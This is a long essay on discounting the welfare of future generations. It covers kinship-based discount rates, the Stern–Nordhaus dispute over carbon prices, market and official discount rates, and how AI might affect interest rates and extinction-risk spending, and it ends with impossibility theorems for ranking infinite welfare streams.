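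| Years from now | Generations | Weight if concern keeps halving | Weight if it levels off at 1/500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.501 |
| 90 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 17 | 1 in 104,000 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 1 in 11 billion | 0.002 |

The steady halving is hard to defend beyond a few generations. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so however small the addition, a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. If one of us outweighs 104,000 descendants in 500 years, then one of us should also outweigh 104,000 living strangers. Mogensen applies this test to a rate of 1.5%, which lowers the figure to 1,710, and finds even that excessively clannish. He suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below about 1/500.

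The test still applies when we take humanity's point of view. Humanity has no living strangers, but Mogensen points out that we might have discovered people on other planets. It is only luck that we haven't, and luck shouldn't change how much we may discount our descendants.

The floor of 1/500 barely changes the weights for the first century but makes them vastly larger later on. At a constant population, every 500 years of human survival adds the equivalent of one year of present welfare. If humanity lasts about 22,000 years, the constant part of the weight adds up to as much as the part that keeps halving.

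Moving from individual families to humanity raises a further difficulty. Suppose each of us gives a child half the weight we give ourselves, a grandchild a quarter, and so on. A child has two living parents, who each give her a weight of one half. Someone born a generation later has four grandparents in the generation now alive, who each give her a quarter, and someone born a generation after that has eight great-grandparents, who each give her an eighth. The total is always 1. If humanity's concern for a future person were the sum of the weights her living ancestors give her, it would not fall from one generation to the next, and δ would be zero. Mogensen can reject this sum, because he denies that individual reasons simply transfer to a group, given that no group is anyone's parent. But he then needs another account of how humanity's concern weakens, and he leaves that question for later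 work.

### Withholding help and imposing risk

A preference for nearer people may justify spending money on them instead of on later generations, but it doesn't necessarily justify putting later generations in danger. Parfit thought special ties make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm, so even a justified preference for our children would not let us discount future deaths from buried nuclear waste.

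Mogensen argues that personal ties seem to matter when we cause harm as well as when we give aid. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but that this is much harder to justify if the one is your own child. Lloyd makes the same point about friends. He also reports that some people think nearness in time matters even more for killing than for saving, but leaves open whether they are right.

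The trolley example shows only that your child has more protection from you than a stranger has, not that the stranger has less than the usual amount. A mother may spend her savings on her daughter's education even though the money could have saved strangers' lives, but she may not poison a stranger's well to pay the fees. Similarly, a generation might decline to make itself poorer for people in 2500 and still have no right to leave them a danger from which it profits.

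Mogensen also replies that a large policy changes who is born, so the people who suffer from it a few centuries later might never have existed without it, and in one sense it has harmed nobody. This argument has some force for waste that leaks in the year 2500, but very little for a catastrophe twenty years from now, because most of its victims are already alive.

### Whether a government may act on the preference

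Mogensen thinks that we may put our own welfare ahead of our descendants' but don't have to, and parents often don't. Among later people, he thinks we have a duty to give the nearer ones some preference, though much less than morality allows. For example, a parent may buy her child an expensive present instead of a cheap one, even though the money saved could do far more good for children in extreme poverty. She would also do nothing wrong by buying the cheap one and giving the rest away. According to Lloyd, Kelleher has some sympathy for the view that we may put nearer people first but does not defend it.

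A government can't justify a steep discount rate by saying that kinship requires one. It can say that its citizens are entitled to keep some resources for themselves and their children, and that taxing them heavily to benefit people in 2500 would override this entitlement. A critic could reply that people in 2500 have no vote and no other protection. I think the entitlement is real, but it only limits how much a government may take from its citizens. Officials can't use it to compare two groups of future people when helping either would cost the same.

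The kinship argument also supports some official rates better than others. At the UK Treasury's 0.5%, the weight on future welfare takes more than 1,200 years to fall to Mogensen's floor of 1/500, so it would stay above that floor for almost everything a government appraises. At 1.5% it takes about 420 years, and at 2.3% about 270.

### What the preference implies for extinction

Extinction in the next few decades would kill the people whom this view favours most. If concern halves every thirty years, seven-eighths of the weight falls within ninety years, largely on people now alive, their children and their grandchildren. If humanity died out thirty years from now, but would otherwise have continued at 8 billion people, the discounted loss would be equivalent to 173 billion years of life today.

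Suppose the catastrophe in the AI example from Greaves and colleagues would come in thirty years. Their £1 billion of grants lowers its chance by 0.001 percentage points, which under the steady halving is worth about 1.7 million years of life. That is one forty-year life for every £23,000, compared with about £2,500 for the best programmes that help people now. A donor who accepted the halving should therefore prefer those programmes, unless the grants worked at least nine times as well as supposed.

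The floor of 1/500 reverses that result. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving for a billion years, as Greaves and colleagues assumed, the cost falls to about £250 per life. Mogensen accepts that concern for very large future populations could still dominate our decisions, and that discounting for kinship doesn't by itself protect the present generation from heavy demands.

Lloyd thinks that giving nearer people more weight could weaken the case for preventing extinction. He cites an estimate that work against engineered diseases costs between $0.10 and $100 per year of life. At $0.10, $3,500 would add 500 future lives, while the same sum given to a malaria charity would save one person now. The malaria charity then does more good if each future life counts for less than 1/500 of a present one. At $100, adding a future life costs $7,000, and the malaria charity does more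 good even without discounting.

Beard and Kaczmarek claim instead that pure time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction. They argue that it greatly reduces our obligation to make the future a little better, but that extinction would destroy all future welfare, a loss so large that it still matters greatly after discounting. This argument is persuasive for ranking different ways to help the future, but less so when the alternative is to help people now, because if humanity would otherwise last ten thousand years, the steady halving reduces the value of its future by a factor of about 230.

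The argument about one-way help provides better support. It favours the present because later people can usually help themselves and one another, but every generation after 2050 would depend entirely on people alive before then to prevent an extinction that year. The argument is much weaker for dangers that will not arise until 2400, which people living closer to that date may be able to prevent.

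## The case for taking the rate from markets and citizens

Many economists base the discount rate on what people do, whereas the arguments from impartiality and kinship begin with what we owe to later people. Households and firms trade present consumption against future consumption whenever they save, borrow or invest, and these economists think a government should use the rate at which they do so. This is called the descriptive approach, and its best-known defender is William Nordhaus of Yale.

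Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argues that the best investments for now are mostly in equipment, technology and education, and that spending on cutting emissions should rise as societies get richer. Part of his case is that public money has other uses, so a project that returns less than those uses leaves future people with less than they could have had.

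Another argument is that officials in a democracy answer to their citizens, who seem to be impatient, so a government has no mandate to set δ at zero on philosophers' advice. Tarsney, who rejects this argument, thinks it may be the most common defence of pure time preference. Nordhaus adds that ethics doesn't single out a rate of zero. We might hold that each generation should leave as much capital as it inherited, or that we should do the best we can for the poorest generation. Under the second principle, we would consume more today, because later generations will probably be richer.

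### Stern and Nordhaus on the price of carbon

Nordhaus was replying to a 2006 report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the possibility of extinction, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate for money of 1.4%. Nordhaus's own model, DICE, also had η at 1, but its δ started at 3% and fell to about 1% over three centuries. He ran the model with his own values and then with others to see how much of the disagreement came from discounting. The prices below are the charges per ton of carbon at which cutting one more ton costs as much as the damage it avoids.

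| Calculation | δ | η | Carbon price for 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, standard values | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17 |
| DICE, only δ changed | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| DICE, δ and η both changed | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |
| Stern's report | 0.1% | 1 | $311 |

With its standard values, DICE recommends cutting emissions by 14% in 2050. Changing only δ makes it recommend cutting them by half in 2015 and multiplies the carbon price by nine, so discounting explains most of the gap between Nordhaus and Stern. Stern's price is still about twice this higher price, and Nordhaus could not identify the reason because the two models differ in other ways.

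The third run shows that Nordhaus objects less to a low δ itself than to pairing it with an η of 1, because together they imply a much lower return on capital than investors earn. Using Stern's figures, he projects that consumption per person will rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200. An extra dollar would then do about a twelfth as much good as it does now if η is 1, but only about 1/290 as much if η is 2.25. The higher η therefore offsets the lower δ, and the carbon price returns almost to its original level.

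He also finds some consequences of Stern's values unacceptable. The world would have to cut its consumption by about 14% to save as much as they require. In a bad climate scenario, people in 2200 would consume $81,000 each instead of $94,000, so people who consume $7,600 each would sacrifice for people over ten times as rich, even after the climate damage. This is the appeal to equality again, and it does not apply to extinction, because the people who would have had $81,000 would not exist.

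Another of Nordhaus's examples is less persuasive. Suppose scientists discover a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. Nordhaus calculates that on Stern's values the world should pay 15% of a year's consumption, or about $7 trillion, to remove it, and he calls this absurd. With a constant population, Stern's values give about 8%, because at a δ of 0.1% all the years after 2200 together count for as much as 820 present years, and 0.01% of each comes to about 8% of one year. Since the loss would be permanent, a single payment of that size to prevent it is not obviously foolish.

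Nordhaus has a better point about uncertainty. If the flaw had a 10% chance of being real, Stern's values would still justify paying about $1 trillion, and almost as much if the losses began in 2400. Slightly revising a guess about the distant future could therefore redirect enormous sums today. He imagines governments that use near-zero discount rates starting wars over technologies that might exist in three hundred years.

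### What a market rate leaves open

If capital returns 5% and consumption grows by 2% a year, the Ramsey rule fits those figures equally well with δ at 3% and η at 1 or with δ at zero and η at 2.5. Nordhaus himself gives this example. δ is hard to infer from market returns because a rate of return is a single number that reflects both impatience and expected growth.

The difficulty hardly matters for climate policy, because both pairs of values lead to similar carbon prices. It matters a great deal for extinction, because an endless future of constant size counts for as much as 33 years of present welfare if δ is 3%, and 1,000 years if δ is 0.1%. Someone who accepts every market price must still determine η on other grounds before she can know how bad extinction would be.

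Market rates also vary, partly because investors demand a higher return for bearing risk. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) doubted Stern's very low rate but also thought economists were much less sure which interest rate to use for climate change than their debate suggested. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3%, and about $1,150 at 7%.

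People born in 2150 don't trade in today's markets, so prices reflect only the choices of people alive now, and those with more money influence them more. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) accept that we should compare public projects with market returns, but argue that market rates have limited authority on ethical questions. Nordhaus could answer that people in 2150 would surely want us to choose whichever investment leaves them best off.

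### Paying later people instead

Suppose £1 billion of sea walls built now would prevent £20 billion of flood damage in 2126. Invested at 5% a year, the same money would grow to about £131 billion by then. The people of 2126 could repair the damage and keep the rest, so they too should prefer the investment. The argument applies even for someone who has no pure time preference and gives their welfare the same weight as ours.

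However, this argument depends on the money staying invested. If each of three generations spends half of what it receives, only £16 billion reaches 2126, and the sea walls would have been better. If the government doesn't build the walls and taxpayers spend the £1 billion on holidays, the people of 2126 face the flood without a fund. The return on capital is the right comparison only to the extent that the money would otherwise have been invested and stayed invested.

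The opportunity-cost argument also requires that money can replace what people lose. A fund can pay to rebuild houses, but it can't bring back someone who drowned or compensate people for never having existed. So the argument gives no reason to discount their lives.

The market rate can still help a government decide when to spend. If it invests £1 billion at 5% for twenty years, it will have £2.65 billion to spend on AI safety research. Waiting makes sense if the danger is more than twenty years away and later research works about as well as early research. If the danger comes in ten years, the money will have grown by 63% but will still be unspent.

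### Which of the citizens' preferences

A government that wants to defer to its citizens must first find out what they prefer, and different methods give very different answers. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments by Matousek and others, in which adults discounted at an average of about 33% a year. Frederick's survey about saving lives implied only 1.2%. Economists who model the whole economy typically use about 5%. A benefit thirty years away has a weight of about 1 in 5,200 at a 33% rate, compared with 0.23 at 5%.

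These figures measure different attitudes. Someone in an experiment who chooses $100 now over $130 next year may be short of cash or doubt that the experimenter will pay. Her choice also concerns her own money, so it is weak evidence of how she thinks the state should treat strangers. Growiec and Prettner add that experimental results vary widely with the setting and that people tend to be less patient about health than about money. They suspect that individual preferences may not combine simply into a single rate for society.

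Tarsney doubts that citizens want officials to copy their impatience, even when we can measure it. David Hume called his own preference for nearer and smaller goods a "natural infirmity" and hoped to free himself from it. Many people feel the same about their spending or their diets. Hume also noticed that he preferred the greater of two goods when both were a year away, but switched to the smaller one as it came close. A government that switched in the same way would keep abandoning its plans.

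Even a settled preference would be held only by people who can vote, and Tarsney repeats Broome's complaint that majority rule gives future generations no voice in decisions that affect them profoundly. He also agrees with Parfit that the appeal to democracy addresses a different question, because we can still ask what citizens ought to want.

That reply is correct about ethics, but it doesn't tell an official what to do while her citizens remain impatient. Most people would object if a finance minister failed to persuade the public and then doubled taxes anyway to benefit people in the year 3000. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley accept this kind of democratic limit, and base their case for spending on catastrophic risks mainly on the interests of people alive now. The limit is weaker when a policy would harm later people. Tarsney says a country may not cause a famine in a neighbouring country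 even if it has no duty to relieve one there.

### When nobody knows the right rate

Even someone who accepts market rates can't know what capital will earn in 2300. In 1998 Weitzman showed that this uncertainty lowers the rate we should use for distant dates. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 4% forever, with equal odds. The expected present value of a later benefit is the average of its present values at those two rates, which is higher than its present value at the average rate of 2.5%.

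| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 4% | Average weight | Single rate giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.17% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.19 | 1.64% |
| 500 | 0.0067 | 2 in a billion | 0.0034 | 1.14% |
| 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 | almost zero | 2 in 100,000 | 1.07% |

After a few centuries, the 4% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls towards 1%, the lowest rate the planner thinks possible. A benefit 500 years from now counts about 900 times as much as it would at a steady 2.5%.

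The result requires the unknown rate to persist. If the rate were randomly set at 1% or 4% each year, high and low years would offset each other and the effective rate would stay near 2.5%. The economist Christian Gollier raised another problem. The effective rate rises with time if we calculate what a pound invested now will be worth later, rather than what a future pound is worth now. In a century, a pound grows to £2.70 at 1% or £54.60 at 4%, and the average of £28.70 implies a rate of about 3.4%. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that the conflict disappears once we allow for how much an extra pound benefits people in each case, and that the falling rate is the right one for the distant future.

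This kind of decline doesn't produce the reversals that arise when each generation favours its own contemporaries. If people in 2126 have learned that the rate is 4%, they will discount more steeply than we planned because they will have information that we lacked.

The same arithmetic applies to doubt about δ itself. Someone might give a 10% chance to the view that δ is zero and a 90% chance to the view that it is 3%. If we can average across moral views as we average across forecasts, and each view gives present welfare the same importance, she should never give later welfare less than a tenth of the weight of present welfare. Her small credence in impartiality then dominates her judgement about the distant future.

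### Experts and official rates

Governments that don't want to rely on philosophers or markets can ask specialists. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The median recommendation was a risk-free rate of 2% for long-term public projects, and more than three-quarters of respondents found that rate acceptable. The median answer for δ was 0.5%, and the most common was zero. Most respondents thought governments should give ethical arguments more weight than evidence of how people behave. Nesje and others (2023) then surveyed philosophers and found that the philosophers' recommendations led to much the same climate policies as the economists', though for different reasons.

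Agreement on a 2% discount rate helps in evaluating a railway or a carbon tax. It helps much less with extinction, because the rate applies to money rather than welfare. Experts can agree on 2% and still disagree about δ, the discount rate for welfare. An expert who sets δ at zero gives everyone's welfare full weight, while one who sets it at 0.5% values an endless future of constant size at 200 years of present welfare.

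British practice is closer to these experts' views than to Nordhaus's, because the Treasury does not base its rate on the return on capital. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury promised to re-examine the rate so that appraisals would treat projects with distant benefits fairly. Critics had complained that the rate "unfairly undermines" such projects, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. The Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom, two of the economists behind the 2018 survey, to do the review. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged them in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* not to switch to a rate based on the opportunity cost of capital. After their review, the headline rate fell to 3%.

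American practice relies more on markets, and it has changed direction twice in three years. Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version called for two rates, 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the new rate applied to effects up to 2079 and then fell gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

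In January 2025 the White House (2025) ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke this version and reinstate the old one. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports a legal objection to the order, based on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. That April, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, replaced the companion guidance on federal programmes with its 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7%. The rates OMB (2026) issued the following March are for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether to lease or buy, and don't apply to regulation or public investment.

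Both versions of Circular A-4 took their rates from markets. The 7% rate approximates what private capital earns before tax, while the 3% and the later 2% come from the returns on government bonds over earlier decades. A benefit a century away is worth about 120 times as much at 2% as at 7%, so the choice of market can matter as much as the decision to use market rates at all.

### How AI could change market rates

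Under the Ramsey rule, fast growth would raise the discount rate for money. With Freeman and Groom's values, the rate is about 2.4% when growth is 1.5% a year. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the rate would be 13%, and an extra pound thirty years later would have a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.49.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to infer what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth early, so they borrow more and save less, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) have to rise to attract lenders. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, since they may not live to spend the money. Both expectations should therefore push rates up.

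Suppose investors think there is an even chance that annual growth over the next thirty years will be 10% or 1.5%. The average of the two weights is about 0.26, which implies a thirty-year rate of 4.6%. Now suppose they expect growth of 1.5% but think there is an even chance that humanity will be extinct by then. The weight of 0.49 falls by half, which implies a rate of 4.7%. The rates are so close that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors see an even chance of rapid growth or of extinction.

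Chow and colleagues first published the argument in a forum post, when real rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their inference assumes that investors who expected transformative AI would act on that expectation as the theory requires.

Interest rates might not rise even if investors expect transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. An extra pound soon matters less if people have more of the goods they already buy, but they may save more now if they expect to want a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to a life. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) makes clear that the prediction of higher rates depends on people expecting to be richer on average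 across the economy. The gains may go mostly to the owners of AI companies, and workers who fear for their wages may save more and pull rates down. Fear of extinction may also have little effect on rates, because someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction must still provide for the years in which it hasn't happened.

If rapid growth or fear of extinction did raise market rates, a government that copied those rates could make serious mistakes. If growth were the cause, the government might discount lives at a high rate that suits only money. If fear of extinction were the cause, it would give the future less weight just when protecting it had become most urgent. Growiec and Prettner call this a paradox, because acknowledging the danger makes people more impatient and so less willing to pay to prevent it. Officials should not use that rate to evaluate a programme that would reduce the danger.

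## Whether undiscounted welfare can be added up over an endless future

A planner who rejects both market rates and special ties can still face two problems if she sets δ at zero. She may have to ask people today to save nearly everything they earn, and if humanity never dies out, she may be unable to say which of two futures is better. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, report that Arrow attributed both worries to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. They call the first the weak argument for discounting and the second the strong argument, because the second is a claim that treating generations equally leads to a contradiction.

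### How much a patient society would save

In the simplest model of growth, all income comes from capital, which earns a fixed return r. The best plan then lets consumption grow at (r − δ)/η a year, which is the Ramsey rule solved for growth. Income can keep growing at that rate only if capital does too, so people must add (r − δ)/η each year to every pound of capital. Since each pound earns r, the share of income they save is

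(r − δ)/(ηr).

With r at 4%, the shares are as follows.

| Pure time preference δ | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 49% | 32.5% |
| 1% | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 3% | 25% | 12.5% | 8% |

Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, used this calculation to criticise Stern, whose pure time discount rate of 0.1% and elasticity of marginal utility of 1 imply saving 97.5% of income. Britain was then saving about 15%, and Dasgupta called 97.5% "patently absurd". He objected on moral grounds, because saving so much would impoverish people today. Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, contrasts this moral objection with Weitzman's descriptive objection to the same implied saving rates.

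Dasgupta had little problem with a δ of 0.1%. He objected to setting η at 1, because that means spending huge amounts on later people even if they will be much better off than we are. Raising η to 2 halves the saving rate, but bringing it down to 15% with δ at 0.1% would take an η of 6.5. An extra pound would then do only about a ninetieth as much good for someone twice as rich, and few people care that much about inequality. Dasgupta also warned that a higher η could justify either more or less spending on climate change, because it also gives more weight to the chance that warming will leave people poor.

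The model exaggerates the problem because its economy grows only when people save. Suppose instead that better technology raises output by 2% a year and that capital receives 30% of income. In the long run, Stern's values imply a return of 0.1% + 1 × 2% = 2.1%, so capital is worth about 14 years of income (0.30/0.021). To keep capital growing as fast as output, people must add 2% to it each year, which takes about 29% of income. With η at 2, the share falls to 15%, the British figure. A country that starts with less capital would save more while it catches up. More realistic models can still imply high saving. *Justifying social discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2011) reports that the economist James Mirrlees calculated that, without discounting, present generations should save up to half their net income.

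The remaining reply is to limit sacrifice, a position Arrow himself defended. A planner who accepts this limit can still set δ to zero when comparing later generations with one another.

Saving rates this high can also arise when the future is finite. If humanity will last exactly a thousand years, δ is zero and η is 1, the best plan in the simple model is to consume a thousandth of the initial capital in the first year. Capital earns 4%, so people save 97.5% of their income, the same share as with Stern's values and no end date.

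### Consumption postponed for ever

In an endless future there may be no best plan. With δ at zero and η at 1, the formula gives a saving rate of 100%, so every generation invests everything and consumes nothing. Any plan that allows some consumption is better than that, but saving a little more would always improve any such plan.

Arrow restated Koopmans's argument with a simpler case. Every generation receives the same income in goods that it can't store, and only the first can invest. Each unit the first generation gives up yields a small benefit to every later generation, forever. Its loss is finite, while the later gains add up without limit, so investing more is always better until it has invested its whole income. If it would starve without any income, there is no best amount to keep, because however little it keeps, keeping half as much would be better.

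The same thing happens when generations share something that doesn't grow. Suppose they divide a cake of size 1, and each generation's welfare is the square root of the size of its slice. Dividing the cake equally among 100 generations gives a total welfare of 10, and among 10,000 a total of 100. Including more generations always raises the total, but dividing the cake equally among infinitely many leaves each with nothing.

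Despite these cases, a planner can sometimes use a zero rate without paradox. Ramsey assumed that welfare has a ceiling, which he called bliss, and added up how far people fall short of it. In the simple growth model with η at 2, δ at zero and r at 4%, consumption grows by 2% a year and the yearly shortfall shrinks at the same rate. The shortfalls add up to about fifty times the first year's, so the planner can compare plans by their finite totals.

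A positive δ doesn't always prevent the paradox either. If η is 0.5, a fund that grows by 4% a year can provide a feast that does 2% more good for each year people postpone it. With δ at 1%, they should still postpone it for ever. Most economists think η is higher than 0.5, but the example shows that the paradox depends on η and the return as well as on δ.

### Treating generations equally without ignoring anyone

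The deeper problem is how to rank futures that never end. Economists represent such a future as a stream, an endless list with one welfare level for each generation. If everyone has a good life, the welfare levels add up to infinity, and the total stays infinite even if a thousand generations suffer. The planner therefore needs some other way to compare streams.

Two requirements seem hard to reject. Under the strong Pareto principle, one welfare stream is better than another if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none. Anonymity, which expresses temporal impartiality, requires that rearranging welfare levels among generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.

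These requirements contradict each other if she may rearrange infinitely many generations at once. Suppose generations alternate between bad and good lives, giving the stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …). She can move the second generation's 1 to the first, the fourth's to the second, the sixth's to the fourth, and so on, while moving the first generation's 0 to the third, the third's to the fifth, and so on. The result is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), in which the first generation is better off and nobody is worse off. Anonymity implies that the two streams are equally good, but the Pareto principle implies that the new one is better.

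Most economists therefore adopt a weaker condition, finite anonymity, which covers only rearrangements of welfare among a finite number of generations. This still rules out pure time preference, because if swapping the welfare of people in 2030 and 2500 makes no difference, when they live can't affect how much their welfare counts.

### What Diamond and Basu and Mitra proved

Even finite anonymity conflicts with other properties that a planner might want. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy finite anonymity, the strong Pareto principle and continuity. Continuity requires that if every stream in a series is at least as good as some alternative, and the series gets ever closer to a final stream, then the final stream is also at least as good as that alternative. Diamond's result measures the distance between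 two streams by the largest difference for any one generation.

An example shows how the conflict arises. The first generation has welfare 0, and later generations come in groups of every size. The group of ten has welfare levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the group of a hundred has levels 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Suppose the levels of the first generation and the group of a hundred are reassigned among them, so that the first generation gets 1 and each generation in the group gets 0.01 less than it had. The generation that had 0.01 then gets the first generation's 0.

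Each member of the group ends up 0.01 lower, and the first generation gains 1. Only 101 generations have traded places, so the new stream is as good as the old one. In a group of a million, each member loses a millionth. As the groups get larger, these streams approach one in which the first generation gains 1 and nobody loses anything. Continuity implies that this stream is also as good as the old one, but the Pareto principle implies that it is better.

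The problem here may be continuity. The losses add up to 1 however thinly the planner spreads them, but this measure of distance depends only on the largest one. Someone who cares about total welfare has no reason to treat a million tiny losses as almost nothing.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no rule for assigning a real number to each stream satisfies both finite anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, even if the rule doesn't have to be continuous and welfare can take only two values.

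To see why, assign a different fraction between 0 and 1 to each generation, so that every fraction is used. For any number r between 0 and 1, consider the stream in which generations with fractions below r have welfare 1 and the rest have 0. Raising one more generation to 1 must raise the score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. A larger r adds infinitely many good lives, so its stream must score above that whole gap. Each r therefore has its own gap, and the gaps don't overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are more numbers r than fractions, so the gaps can't all fit on the number line.

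A weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when every generation gains, is sometimes compatible with giving each welfare stream a numerical score. If welfare comes in whole units starting at zero, the planner can score each stream by its worst-off generation, but this score ignores improvements for all other generations. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) covers some of the cases in between, and *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) examines another.

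### Rankings that nobody can write down

A planner can rank streams without scoring them. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete rankings satisfy both finite anonymity and the strong Pareto principle. He began with a partial ranking, in which one stream beats another if some finite rearrangement of it is better for someone and worse for nobody. He then extended this ranking to all remaining pairs using a general theorem that relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume a choice of one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for choosing.

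Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this reliance is unavoidable. He assumed that welfare can take any value from 0 to 1 and required only finite anonymity and the weaker Pareto principle. The standard axioms of set theory, with the limited form of choice that most of economics uses, can neither prove nor disprove that a complete ranking meeting these requirements exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can explicitly describe a ranking and prove that it meets them.

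Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result for the case where welfare is always either 0 or 1 and the Pareto principle applies only to gains for infinitely many generations. Complete rankings of this kind can be proved to exist, but none can be described explicitly.

Zame also claimed, incorrectly, that these rankings leave almost all pairs of streams tied. Greinecker and Nielsen show in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to his paper, that some of the rankings put one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's other theorems stand. The corrected result is of little help to a planner, because Greinecker and Nielsen also rely on the axiom of choice and give her no way to find out which stream ranks higher.

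### Ways out and what they cost

The planner can keep both anonymity and the Pareto principle by giving up completeness. Under the overtaking criterion, which goes back to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, she adds up welfare generation by generation and prefers the stream whose running total eventually stays ahead by some fixed amount. Suppose preventing extinction lowers our welfare by ten units, and each later generation then enjoys one unit. The running total for survival moves ahead after ten later generations, so the planner can prefer survival without calculating an infinite total.

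But a planner who uses overtaking can't rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the first stream's lead disappears every second generation. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero 2007) proves that no numerical score can preserve the criterion. The result can also depend on the order of addition. If a policy helps two generations in every three and harms the third by the same amount, its running total moves ahead. Adding the same gains and losses in another order could put it behind, because infinitely many generations gain and infinitely many lose. A planner who thinks dates are irrelevant therefore has to explain why she adds in order of date. Overtaking doesn't remove Koopmans's paradox either, because each further postponement can overtake the last.

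Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, looks for a way of valuing resources that doesn't underestimate the future's interests. Her complaint about ordinary discounting is that it makes the present a dictator. Suppose welfare each year lies between 0 and 1, and two plans differ only in that one gives people this year 1 and the other gives them 0. With δ at 1%, nothing that happens more than about 460 years from now could reverse the planner's preference. A rule that looked only at the distant future would make the future a dictator instead. Chichilnisky's criterion combines the two:

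(1 − ω) × discounted total welfare + ω × long-run level of welfare,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1.

This gives each stream a score and respects the Pareto principle, but it violates finite anonymity because the discounted part still favours earlier generations. It can also bring back endless postponement. Suppose a one-time sacrifice of 100 units would raise welfare by one unit in every later year. With δ at 2%, the discounted benefit is only 50 units, so the discounted part of the score rises each time people put off the sacrifice. The long-run part is the same whenever they make it, as long as they eventually do. Every delay is therefore an improvement, but if ω is large enough, never making the sacrifice is the worst choice.

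Zuber and Asheim discount welfare by rank instead of time. The worst-off generation gets a weight of 1, the next worst-off might get 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on, whenever they live. If every generation is richer than the last, this gives the same result as ordinary discounting, and the planner avoids demanding heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for richer ones. If climate change will make later generations poorer than us, they get more weight than we do. The approach therefore supports Nordhaus's gradual policy if later generations will be better off despite climate change, and strong action if they will be worse off.

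Their rule treats generations equally under every rearrangement, even an infinite one, so it must give up part of the Pareto principle. In the stream (1, 0, 0, 0, …), the first generation ranks behind infinitely many worse-off generations and gets no weight, so its good life adds nothing. This makes the rule unsuitable for decisions about extinction. If we count non-existence as zero, every future in which humanity dies out ends in infinitely many zeros. A future of ten years is then no worse than one of ten million, if everyone who lives has a good life.

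The planner can also deny that she faces an endless future. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that undiscounted expected welfare has a finite total if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. A risk of extinction can make the expected number finite, but even a one-in-a-million chance of an endless future would make it infinite.

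### Whether the theorems support discounting

Someone who discounts at a positive rate can rank and score a wide range of endless welfare streams and respect the Pareto principle, giving up only finite anonymity. The theorems show that she can't have all of these properties together, but not which one she should abandon. Anyone who finds equal treatment more compelling than a complete ranking can reject completeness instead. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006) observe in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* that the conditions from which Koopmans derived discounting look compelling but lead to outcomes that are hard to justify.

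Koopmans may not have meant his result as an argument against impartiality. Chichilnisky and colleagues quote him explaining that he was trying to define impatience for a consumer, and gave the consumer an endless life to avoid the complications of ageing. Elsewhere he expressed "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. Diamond told Stern that such results should not settle whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

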